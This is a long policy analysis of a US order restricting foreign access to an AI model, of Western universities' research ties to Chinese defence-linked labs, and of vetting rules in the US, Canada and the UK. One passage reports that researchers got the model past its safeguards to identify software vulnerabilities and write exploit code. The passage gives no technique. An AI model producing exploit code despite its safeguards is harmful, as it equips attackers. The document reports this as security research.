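| Unreleased models, or tests of what a model knows about weapons or hacking | Also a review of travel, contacts and financial ties with countries of concern |
| Raw weights, or the means to disable safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, adapted from government security clearances |

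Under such a plan, a Chinese engineer who works on a chatbot's interface at an American lab would need only the basic checks. The engineer would face the deeper review before joining a team that tests an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons, and the lab might also need a deemed-export licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Some licence exceptions let nationals of partner countries see controlled technology, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The State Department's separate arms rules have a policy of denying them licences, so Just Security expects labs to keep them out of some weapons tests.

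The review of contacts comes from those arms rules, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled material. It is fairer than a flat ban, though the difference may be smaller than it sounds. Regular travel to a listed country and continuing contact with its nationals both count as warning signs, and most Chinese researchers with parents in China have both. A lab that treated either as disqualifying would in effect be screening by nationality, so someone has to judge whether the contact is, for example, a mother in Wuhan or a former supervisor at a weapons institute.

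Labs may also lack the information they need to vet staff. In California, an employer that commissions a background report from an outside investigator must tell the candidate, get written permission and offer a copy. A counter-intelligence specialist told the Senate that these requirements can deter companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting and send the lab only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter listed help with vetting staff as one way agencies could work with AI companies.

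A control plan would not have exempted Anthropic from the June order, which required a licence for every foreign employee, however well the company had vetted them. Such plans work when the government specifies which information is controlled and leaves the employer to restrict access to it. Control plans also don't cover customers, who were the reason for the global shutdown.

### The cost to customers and allies

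The order was aimed at foreigners but also affected American businesses. Legion, an American company, lost the model entirely because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Even if Anthropic had been able to, Legion's Canadian developers would have lost access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Defenders use these models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, so the order also took a tool away from them.

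Allied governments had no say in the directive and little information about it. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The exemption of 26 June covered only American institutions and their staff, so a power company in Germany or a bank in Seoul had to wait.

Singapore's government reacted more calmly. In parliament, Kenneth Tiong asked how the country would secure access to frontier AI against further US restrictions, and how large a lag behind the frontier it could accept. Singapore's digital ministry replied on 7 July that frontier models are helpful for advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses make up a small proportion of demand (MDDI, 2026). The ministry expects export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access "for the foreseeable future", and will maintain a range of models from multiple providers.

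The ministry did not say how large a lag was acceptable, and a lag of a few months does the most harm in cybersecurity, one of its two examples. Its plan to diversify is still bad for the United States. A customer that expects Washington to cut off access to American models has a reason to keep a Chinese open model in reserve, and American developers cannot screen the people who use that model.

### The security case and the breadth of the order

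The government's concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration issued the order only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

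Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify them. It also found that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. If so, Chinese military intelligence could get everything in that report from a Chinese model, without access to Fable.

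These tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, though, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, so a wider bypass would expose abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic expects someone to find such a bypass eventually. An official who saw one safeguard fail within three days of release could reasonably fear that others would fail too. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the fix.

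Evidence that a hostile intelligence service was already using the bypass would be the strongest reason for acting so fast. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) recounts a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group of doing so, though Semafor could not establish the reason for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. The government has published nothing to support the suspicion.

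Nationality was a poor test for any of these risks, since American criminals could have used the bypass too. Export law gave Commerce a quick way to restrict foreigners, but recalling a faulty product from everyone would have required a different power. The government probably wanted Fable off the market until Anthropic had repaired it, and got that result because Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. An order openly suspending Fable for a fixed period while the government and Anthropic tested a repair would have dealt with the bypass without affecting Mythos partners or foreign staff.

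Developers should prepare for another such letter, whatever they think of the first. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Collecting every user's passport would be excessive. A developer could instead keep current records of its own staff's citizenship and immigration status, and ask business customers to agree in advance to limit access to particular employees on request. It could also build the means to suspend one model for one country or one class of account. These measures would let it comply with a narrow order without cutting off other users, and would let its lawyers propose an alternative to Commerce if it faced a worldwide shutdown.

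## Western universities and two Chinese state-backed AI laboratories

Commerce used export law to cut foreigners off from Fable within hours, but that law does not restrict most joint research papers, so universities mostly decide for themselves which foreign laboratories to work with. In December 2025 Strategy Risks, a business-intelligence firm specialising in China, published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a study of Western collaboration with two Chinese state-backed AI laboratories. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group that opposes authoritarian governments, sponsored the study and summarised it in a press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

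The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI) in 2018. The fullest summary of the case against the two labs is *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) by NTD, a broadcaster strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. Lu Jun, SAIRI's director since 2020, is a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the defence conglomerate that built the platform police in Xinjiang use to select people for detention. SAIRI helped develop an AI-assisted system for shooting training in 2023 and works with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhejiang Lab works with CETC and six institutes of the People's Liberation Army.

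Much of this concerns policing, which is unsurprising in a study for a human rights group. The US definition of a military end user includes national police, so the ministry's institute would probably qualify. A university that cares mainly about weapons should look more closely at Zhejiang Lab's PLA partners and at Lu's background.

### The papers and the grants behind them

Strategy Risks searched publications, grant records and institutional documents, according to The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). The two laboratories published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 with overseas co-authors. Some press reports called these co-authors "Western", but overseas co-authors could also work in countries such as Singapore or Brazil.

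The link to public money comes from the papers' acknowledgements, which name funders. Papers with SAIRI authors credit the US National Science Foundation (NSF) 13 times, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) three times and the Office of Naval Research once. Those are small numbers for more than five years, and they do not show that SAIRI received any of the money. In joint papers, American and Chinese laboratories each list their own grants, so an NSF credit normally means that the agency funded the Americans. The Spectator reports 106 NSF credits across all the papers in the study, so most of them presumably come from papers with Zhejiang Lab.

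Some of the research would be more useful to an army than the rest. In 2024, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Zhejiang Lab, with funding from the NSF and the US Navy, published work on multi-object tracking, which means following several moving objects through a video without confusing them. Drones, police cameras and self-driving cars all need this. A 2022 paper co-written by MIT researchers and partly funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dealt with shifting the phase of light, which has uses in reconnaissance sensors.

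Other examples are much weaker. AlphaTracker, which SAIRI built with American universities, analyses animal behaviour, and Strategy Risks objects that similar software could follow people in a crowd. It objects to an NIH-funded medical imaging project at Stanford for a similar reason. By that standard, almost all computer vision is surveillance research. A university that adopted the standard would have to stop working on computer vision with anyone in China, and would still not know which of its projects to worry about first.

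### Zhejiang Lab at the University of Bath

In Britain, the University of Bath's CAMERA centre, which studies human movement with cameras and AI, announced more than £10 million for a second phase, CAMERA 2.0, and named 27 partners (CAMERA, 2020). The partners included the UK Ministry of Defence and six research institutes abroad, one of which was Zhejiang Lab.

The Human Rights Foundation describes CAMERA 2.0 as a project on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, but the University of Bath's project record does not mention gait recognition and lists the themes as creative technology, digital health and human performance. CAMERA does advertise gait analysis, which clinicians and coaches use to measure how a known person walks, for example after an injury. The two techniques share a good deal of technology for turning video into a moving skeleton, so Zhejiang Lab could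 have learned something useful for surveillance from the medical work.

There is no public evidence that it did. Neither the announcement nor the project record describes any joint work with Zhejiang Lab, and the record, which covers November 2020 to October 2025, does not list the laboratory as a partner. The foundation attributes the whole sum, about $13 million, to the British public research funder. CAMERA credited a public research council and its 27 partners together, so the taxpayer's share may have been smaller. Still, a centre whose partners included both the British defence ministry and a laboratory with ties to the PLA needed a rule about who could see whose data.

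### How a partner without a grant avoids the funder's checks

Strategy Risks points out that Chinese laboratories are "rarely listed as direct grant recipients", and so miss the due diligence that recipients face. Suppose an American professor applies for a grant. The agency checks the professor, the other senior staff and any organisation that will receive a share of the money. No Chinese laboratory appears in the application, perhaps because nobody has thought of involving one. A year into the project, a former student who now works at a laboratory in Hangzhou offers data and a faster algorithm, and becomes a co-author. The agency sends the laboratory no money, so no payment prompts a check, and the agency will learn about the partner only if somebody reads the finished paper.

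The Pentagon was poorly equipped to notice problems with the research it funded. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that the department did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had required safeguards. Some of its research-security offices could not see their own branch's grant records, and branches did not share their assessments of the same people. The department reviewed foreign students only if the proposal named them as key personnel.

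A funder could close much of this gap at little expense by requiring grant holders to report new foreign collaborators before joint work starts, and by searching a publication database once a year for papers that credit its grants. Bath's case needed only a check of the partner named in the announcement, but no public document shows whether Bath or its funder made one.

### What the larger counts measure

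The House committee found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that credited Pentagon funding or support and had Chinese collaborators. The papers drew on a little over 300 grants. In just over half of these papers, the Chinese partner belonged to what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party defined the category broadly in a companion report on Energy Department research. It includes PLA bodies, arms conglomerates, designated defence laboratories, two groups of seven universities with roots in the weapons industry, and China's police and intelligence services. It also includes every one of the dozens of universities that China's defence-science agency helps to run, so a chemist in the civilian department of such a university counts the same as a missile designer. The committee was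 making the case for a law, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, attached to the report a bill that would deny federal science funding to researchers who work with such institutions.

The Center for Research Security and Integrity (CRSI), an American non-profit that helps universities and governments assess foreign partners, used a narrower category. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, counted only work with laboratories that China designates as defence laboratories. They compiled the Chinese and English names of more than 200 candidate laboratories, searched a publication database for papers with American co-authors, and dropped any paper with more than 15 authors, assuming that such large teams involve little real contact. They found 1,793 papers involving 45 laboratories between January 2019 and July 2025. Of those papers, 313 credited federal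 funding.

They then looked up the credited grants on a government spending website, which totaled $943.5 million. That figure counts the full value of each grant, however small a part of it paid for the joint paper. The 11 papers that credit the NIH account for $82.9 million, about $7.5 million each, while the 48 that credit the Army account for $11.7 million, about $244,000 each. This 30-fold difference per paper comes from the size of the grants, not from how much the researchers gave away.

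Stoff and colleagues recognised the problem in some cases and left out $247 billion in contracts for running Energy Department facilities, as well as a $69.8 million Air Force fellowship programme that a single paper had credited as a whole. But they kept the NSF's large multi-year awards to consortia of universities and companies, and the NSF accounts for almost 72% of the total. They call the total an understatement because some authors do not disclose their grants and some records were missing. It probably understates the value of the grants involved, but it must greatly overstate the money spent on work with the Chinese laboratories.

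The defence laboratory designation is also less firm than it sounds. Central South University's State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy has the most papers, with 285 of the 1,793 and 80 of the 313 with federal funding. China does not publicly call it a defence laboratory, and CRSI found only one Chinese source that does. There is still good evidence that it works for the PLA, and CRSI was right to include it.

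Wider definitions produce far larger totals. Stoff earlier counted about 27,000 American papers co-written with Chinese institutions that belong to the military or support defence research. *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), by Strider Technologies, which sells risk intelligence, puts the number of American organisations involved since 2017 at more than 500.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
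|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy Risks | Papers by two Chinese laboratories with overseas co-authors | 2020 to August 2025 | About 3,000 |
| House Select Committee | Papers crediting the Pentagon, with any Chinese collaborator | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 1,400 |
| CRSI | American papers with 45 defence laboratories | January 2019 to July 2025 | 1,793 |
| Stoff, for Congress | American papers with any military or defence-supporting institution | January 2019 to January 2025 | About 27,000 |
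| Strider Technologies | American collaborations with PLA-linked institutes | Since 2017 | About 100,000 |

CRSI's most useful finding may be that a small number of people account for the riskiest links. Four Chinese laboratories appear in about 37% of the papers it examined. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, has 88 papers, the most of any American institution. Most of its collaborations involve one senior professor and one research group at Central South University, who seem to have worked together since before 2010. A university could review ties like these one by one. Few seem to have done so, since CRSI expected years of official warnings to reduce the number of papers and found only a modest fall in 2024. Six of the 11 universities that the NSF pays to run its research-security centre had researchers with at least ten such papers.

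### What a joint paper can and cannot prove

A joint paper shows that people at two institutions put their names to the same work, but not that they met, that the Americans sent anything they were not about to publish, or that the PLA used the result. Digital Science's *Mission-critical* describes Chinese researchers adding foreign co-authors to papers to make the papers look more credible. A paper published in 2024 may also come from a partnership that ended in 2021.

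The PLA can read a paper once it is published, so refusing a co-author protects only what the paper leaves out, such as unpublished data, failed attempts, access to equipment and the skills a visiting student takes home. Those can matter a great deal. The House committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering which say that a 12-year partnership with an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". The academy may exaggerate the benefits of its own partnerships, but these documents are much better evidence of military benefit than a co-author's address.

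### What the universities answered

The universities in the Strategy Risks study have said very little. None had answered The Epoch Times's questions by publication, according to NTD's article. Fox News asked MIT, Harvard and Princeton for comment and quoted no reply. In a separate inquiry, the House Committee on Education and the Workforce reported that Harvard claimed to lack the infrastructure to identify, track and screen its partnerships. If one of the world's richest universities cannot do this, smaller ones are unlikely to do better without help. Experts told Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, that universities often lack the resources or the resolve to police their foreign ties.

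Individual academics have objected more openly. More than 700 signed a letter asking Congress to drop Moolenaar's bill. The letter's organiser, the Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson, told *Science* that his research on quantum states of matter depends on Chinese expertise and that any military use is so distant that it is "ludicrous to think it needs to be kept secret". That is a good argument against classifying the work but a weaker defence of working with any particular laboratory, since a university can publish everything and still decline to train a weapons institute's staff.

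### How to review a partner

A reviewer should start with the partner's name in its own language. Of CRSI's 45 laboratories, only two use "defence" in any English version of their names, although many have the word in Chinese. The reviewer can take the characters from the partner's Chinese letterhead or papers, then search for every variant of the name.

The next step is to identify the partner's parent body and sister laboratories. The powder metallurgy laboratory belongs to an institute of Central South University that has held a licence to research and produce weapons since 2002. The same institute houses another laboratory with "national defence" in its Chinese name, and the two share some staff. Old versions of a partner's website can also help. In 2019 the powder metallurgy laboratory's page mentioned supplying materials for "strategic weapons", but the current page refers only to "key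 strategies".

The reviewer should next read the funding notes in both Chinese-language and English papers. The laboratory's director has worked on research funded by the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The reviewer should also list the proposed collaborator's co-authors from the past five years and mark those at PLA units or arms makers. It is worth checking the individual as well as the institution, because a large university may have one group that works on missiles and hundreds that do not.

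The reviewer should also ask what the partner could do with the research, whatever the Western side wants it for. CRSI found American researchers studying radar for cars with Chinese partners who were also working on ways to deceive and jam radar. An administrator with a list of names cannot make this judgement, so the reviewer has to know the field.

Finally, the university accepts, sets conditions or refuses. It should normally refuse a PLA body or a defence laboratory, whatever the topic, because, as CRSI says, such laboratories exist to find military uses for what they learn. For partners with looser ties, it could name the people who may take part, share only data that is ready for publication, keep visitors away from other projects, and check the partner's new papers every year. The yearly check matters because a project that began innocently can become risky. According to the House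 committee, a doctoral student at Duke University proposed working with a Chinese laboratory on materials that hide objects from microwaves. The faculty agreed, and the student allegedly passed Duke's unpublished research to China.

### Public tools, their gaps and their age

The best-known tool is the China Defence Universities Tracker, launched in 2019 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank. It is free and rates Chinese institutions by the risk of working with them. CRSI found that many, but not all, of its 45 laboratories appear in the tracker or in a 2022 guide from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee et al., 2022) describes the wider network of state laboratories, including civilian ones. All three sources may be going out of date, because China has begun to merge its civilian and defence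 key laboratories into a new national system. CRSI's appendix is more recent and gives name variants for its 45 laboratories.

The Pentagon also publishes a list named after section 1286 of a 2018 defence act, and from fiscal year 2026 the department may not fund university research with any listed institution. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* usefully gives native-language names and many aliases. But it includes the Central South University laboratory whose name identifies it as a defence laboratory and omits the powder metallurgy laboratory next door.

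It also contains mistakes that would make an exact search fail. Xi'an Jiaotong University appears as "Xi'an Jiatong University". The entry for Harbin Institute of Technology uses traditional characters, which mainland institutions rarely use. The Chinese column for the Air Force Command College contains the words for "institution code". A reviewer who searches for these names as written and finds nothing has therefore learned very little.

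### The review applied to Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab's Chinese name is 之江实验室, or Zhijiang Laboratory, from an old name for the river that runs through Hangzhou. A reviewer who translated the English name back into Chinese would search for the wrong organisation. (SAIRI has the opposite problem, since the separate and better-known Shanghai AI Laboratory has almost the same name in English.)

The Pentagon's Section 1260H list does not include Zhejiang Lab or Zhejiang University, so a search for their names would not flag them. The laboratory's founders, which include Zhejiang University and Alibaba, give more reason for caution. *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a study of European and Chinese AI research, lists the university among institutions with military links. Alibaba is on the Section 1260H list, though it is suing to be removed. Neither fact shows that the laboratory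 does military work, because a founder's other activities may not involve it.

The laboratory's six PLA partners and its ties to CETC matter most, and the reviewer should find out when those partnerships began, which groups they involve and what they have produced. The laboratory's papers would help, since joint work with a PLA institute usually shows in the authors' addresses. Its main funding, $1.25 billion from the province between 2021 and 2023, is less informative because it shows official backing but does not point to the armed forces.

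The answer should depend on the project. A university has good reason to refuse joint work on sensors or on tracking people and vehicles, because the laboratory has partners who could use it directly. A project on crop genetics with a group that has never published with the PLA could go ahead under conditions. Bath's project falls between the two, since movement analysis has both medical and surveillance uses. In October 2020 the laboratory was three years old and had a short record to examine, so accepting the project with limits on data and visitors would have been defensible. Given what Strategy Risks has published since, Bath should now decline.

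SAIRI is the easier case. Its founder, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is on the Pentagon's list, and Kharon reported that one of the university's laboratories had worked on hypersonic missiles for the PLA. SAIRI itself is not listed, so whether the funding ban applies to it depends on how the Pentagon treats offshoots of a listed university. A reviewer should not wait for that answer, because a scientist from a defence conglomerate runs the institute.

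### Microsoft Research Asia and the PLA's university

Companies also form research partnerships, usually with their own money and so without a funder to answer to. The best-known case involves Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that its researchers had written three papers in 2018 with people from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Central Military Commission controls. One was about reconstructing a person's surroundings from a picture of their face. Microsoft replied that its researchers did fundamental work with scholars around the world, published it openly and followed American and local law.

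The reply was probably correct on the law, but the partner was easy to identify from its name. The US Commerce Department had also put it on the Entity List in 2015, saying its supercomputers were believed to support nuclear weapons work. Any of the first steps of a review would have stopped the papers. No public evidence shows that the PLA gained more from them than other readers did.

Microsoft has since tightened its rules, telling the New York Times in January 2024 that the Beijing laboratory no longer hired or worked with students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military, and that it avoided facial recognition. The effect depends on which universities Microsoft means. A rule against PLA academies would exclude few of the people it wants to recruit. The Pentagon's list also includes Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and the University of Science and Technology of China,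 which train many of the country's best AI researchers, so a company that adopted the list would lose much of its reason for having a laboratory in Beijing. The Pentagon's funding ban does not require companies to adopt the list, because the ban applies to money for universities.

Companies appear less often than universities in these counts. Strider Technologies found this in the United States, and its *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) reports the same for Britain, where more than 100 organisations have worked with PLA-linked institutes since 2020. CRSI's 313 federally funded papers include two from General Motors' research centre. Companies also publish less of what they do, so their papers are a poor guide to their partnerships. An intern in a corporate laboratory may see internal code and use the company's computers without writing a paper, so only the company's personnel records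 would show where that intern went next.

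## Banning listed institutions or reviewing each project: the NSF's 2026 policy, Canada and the United Kingdom

In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, decided that reviewing each project by tracing a foreign partner's name, parent body, funders and co-authors was not enough for its own grants. In *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022), a letter to researchers dated 8 July, NSF announced that it would no longer fund research with organisations on US restricted-party lists. It had concluded that safeguards could not make such projects safe enough.

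The NSF planned to start the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. The ban was still a proposal on 4 December, McKenzie reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026).

### What the NSF wants to forbid

The NSF would refuse any grant or contract whose purpose is research with a listed organisation or its employees. It would also restrict "senior/key personnel". According to Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), these are generally the lead researchers and anyone else named in the approved proposal or whose CV accompanies it. They could not work with a listed organisation on research funded by their NSF award. During the award, they also could not hold a position at a listed organisation or take research support from one, whatever the subject.

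A physicist with an NSF grant could therefore still write a paper with researchers at Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the lists, if no NSF money went into it, but could not keep a visiting professorship there. Keeping NSF money out of a particular paper is hard, because one grant often pays for a student, a computer and part of the professor's salary, and all three may contribute to several papers.

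When they submit a proposal, the researchers and an official who signs for the university would certify that they comply. The university would then have to find and stop any forbidden work before spending NSF money on it.

Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* both count twelve lists in the letter's appendix. Steptoe and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) both name seven agencies that keep them: the Departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, the Federal Communications Commission, and Customs and Border Protection.

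UCSF also points out that the government drew up these lists under different laws and for different purposes. The communications regulator's list covers unsafe telecoms equipment, and Homeland Security's names companies tied to forced labour. A ban based on all the lists therefore covers much more than military end use. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed that breadth. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) quotes him praising a policy that would keep federal money from "national security risks or human rights abusers".

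The ban would also give some listings a new effect. Alibaba's Section 1260H listing does not stop an American developer from selling it API access, but the NSF's policy would stop a computer scientist from using an NSF grant to write a paper with an Alibaba engineer.

The lists name hundreds of organisations, including many of the Chinese institutions that do the most research. *Science* magazine described the ban as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions", in a passage carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. That is too strong if taken literally, because China has about 3,000 universities and colleges. RPI gives Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University as examples of listed institutions. It stresses that the ban depends on a listing and not on the country,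 so a Chinese citizen who works only at Stanford would be an acceptable collaborator.

Even careful readers can get the lists wrong. DXY, a Chinese website for doctors, told readers in July that it had not found Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong University listed as whole institutions, but both are on the Pentagon's section 1286 list.

### The TRUST framework

Until then the NSF had been moving towards case-by-case review. In June 2024 it announced the Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST) framework. Scientists judged a proposal's quality first. If the NSF then wanted to fund it, research-security staff looked at the senior researchers' current positions and support, anything those researchers had failed to disclose, and whether the work had a foreseeable use that could harm national security. The staff could clear the project, agree safeguards with the university or advise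 against an award.

The NSF began with proposals in quantum technology and planned to add other sensitive fields later. It argued then that it should manage risk rather than eliminate it, because a funder that accepted no risk would lose the people, data and ideas that foreign partners bring. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had also recommended in March 2024 that the NSF review sensitive projects individually before putting controls on whole fields.

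The NSF gave two general reasons for changing course in 2026. The government had already decided that the listed organisations warranted restrictions, and a ban would match the Department of War's approach and reduce paperwork. Neither addresses the 2024 argument about what American science gains from the partners it would lose. The paperwork argument is stronger, because a university with grants from both agencies could apply one rule. The NSF's letter covers only listed organisations, so the agency could still review other partners one at a time.

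### Why the ban missed 1 October

The NSF tied the ban to the start of its new rules for grant holders, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, which were delayed. The rules drew more than 3,200 comments, as Knott reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (2026). The most contentious provisions, which were unrelated to China, would have made it easier to cancel grants and limited spending on publication, to match a government-wide proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The NSF removed them in late October because the OMB had not finished its own rule.

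The NSF published a revised draft on 28 October that kept the ban on listed organisations, and took comments until 27 November. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and biomedical societies, thanked the NSF for tying the ban to specific government lists, adopting definitions from existing law, and protecting conferences and open, two-way scientific exchanges. A grant holder could therefore hear a Beihang professor's talk and discuss it afterwards. Other research organisations remained unhappy. McKenzie called the draft a "watered-down version" of the earlier changes but reported warnings that it could still complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

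The NSF may have judged some proposals against the policy before publishing its final wording. The University of South Alabama told researchers on its *Research Security* page that the NSF had already begun incorporating the restrictions, ahead of full implementation.

*OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes a draft rule of 29 May that would stop federal grants from paying for collaboration with a wide range of countries. The OMB modelled the rule on the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law against using NASA money for bilateral work with China. China Daily reported that the rule was due to take effect on 1 October, but that a spending resolution blocked it until 11 December. If the rule covers China, as its model suggests, NSF grant holders could lose unlisted Chinese partners too, and the twelve lists would matter much less.

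Congress has considered similar restrictions. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the final version of the last annual defence act left out the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities". In May 2026 Senator Jim Banks proposed the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would apply a prohibition across federally funded research.

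### What a false certificate could cost

The certificate gives the NSF's ban its force. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes recklessly, so a university that never checked could be liable. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. If a court counted an entire $500,000 grant as a loss, the university would owe $1.5 million plus penalties.

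A university that searched the lists, kept a record and missed a badly translated name would have a good defence, because an honest mistake is not fraud. It would be in much more trouble if a department knew that a professor spent every summer at a laboratory in Harbin and nobody told the official who signed the certificate.

NASA has already warned some grant holders that they might face a False Claims Act suit for breaking the Wolf Amendment, according to R&D World.

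Universities cannot yet tell exactly what they would be certifying, because the July letter did not define collaboration. Steptoe advises them to consider joint publications, visiting scholars, shared data and projects with many partners. It also says that buying standard research tools from a listed company might count. Surveying seabirds with a drone from DJI, which is on the Section 1260H list, would not normally be called collaborating with DJI, but a cautious administrator may want the NSF to confirm that it doesn't count.

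It is also unclear when the duty applies. A partner could be unlisted when the professor signs and listed a year later. Steptoe thinks the NSF might ask for further certificates during an award, and could not tell whether the ban would cover existing awards. *Policies and Procedures*, the NSF's earlier answers to questions about foreign talent-recruitment programmes, exempts awards made before the effective date and limits certificates submitted with a proposal to that project, but also requires lead researchers to certify every year. If the NSF follows that pattern, current projects could finish, while new ones would need annual checks.

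### How universities are preparing

Universities are moving the screening of foreign partners from professors to compliance staff. In August the University of Kentucky, which received $37.3 million from the NSF in fiscal 2026, asked researchers with foreign partners on NSF projects to send the partners' names to a central office for screening (University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, 2026). It reminded them in September. RPI tells its staff not to rely on internet searches or their own knowledge of an institution, since agencies update the lists often. It treats a joint paper from NSF-funded work as collaboration and wants to see such papers before they are submitted. The law firm Steptoe recommends that universities stop letting faculty prepare grant applications on their own.

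Harvard's *Collaborations with Institutions on the Federal Restricted Parties List* (2024) shows the approach that the NSF would replace. Harvard's staff were to assess the risk of a partnership using the lists, anything a federal agency had told the university, and public information. A listing counted as evidence, whereas the ban would make it enough to rule out a partnership on any NSF-funded project.

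Administrators will probably refuse more than the NSF requires, because approving a forbidden project exposes the university to a lawsuit, while turning down a lawful one only upsets a professor. Unless the NSF defines collaboration narrowly and answers questions quickly, their caution will stop some papers that the final rule would have allowed.

### Canada's two lists

Canada also bans some collaborations outright, but its ban depends on the research subject as well as the partner. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, announced in January 2024, has applied to federal research grants since May 2024. The government publishes a list of sensitive technology areas and a list of research organisations with ties to military, defence or state-security bodies. The funding councils refuse a grant if the project aims to advance a listed technology and a researcher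 working on it is currently affiliated with a listed organisation or receives support from one.

The technology list has eleven broad categories, including AI, quantum science, robotics, and sensing and surveillance. The first list of organisations had 103 names, of which 85 were in China, 12 in Iran and 6 in Russia. Researchers with named roles in an application sign a statement that they comply, and the councils check some of the statements.

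The rule covers only research that "aims to advance" a listed technology, so it applies to a team improving a computer-vision method but not to one using existing vision software to count fish. This allows a good deal of harmless work that the NSF's ban would stop. But applicants judge for themselves whether their work is covered, and they know that describing their algorithm as a tool for marine biology will help their chances.

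Canada keeps case-by-case review for some projects that have a private company as partner. Since 2021, researchers applying for certain federal grants with such a partner have had to fill in a risk assessment, and the funders can refer worrying cases to the security agencies. A fixed list would work badly for these partners because a company can have a new name, a new owner and no history of publishing.

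### The United Kingdom's vetting and advice

Britain has no general ban on listed universities. It vets certain people who want to enter the country and offers advice on everything else.

The UK Foreign Office runs the vetting scheme, called the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects need a certificate before they can get a visa, as have foreign researchers since May 2021. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allied countries are exempt. Applicants describe their education, past work, funding, publications and planned research. Officials look for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or, since 2020, advanced conventional arms. ATAS therefore comes close to reviewing the purpose of a visit, though officials have to predict how people will use their skills years after leaving.

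Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures the Guardian obtained under freedom-of-information law and published in March 2023. The government widened the scheme in 2020 and again in 2021, so the increase does not show that applicants had become more dangerous. Refused applicants usually learn little about the reasons, and outsiders cannot check whether officials refused the right people.

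For everything else, a university can ask the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), which the government set up in 2021 as a single point of contact on national-security risks. Its advisers can help with a doubtful partner, an export-control question or the terms of a contract, but they do not approve or forbid projects. RCAT is very useful to a small university without its own specialists, but it can help only those who ask, and a professor who sees nothing unusual in a partner is unlikely to ask.

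### One tracking paper in each system

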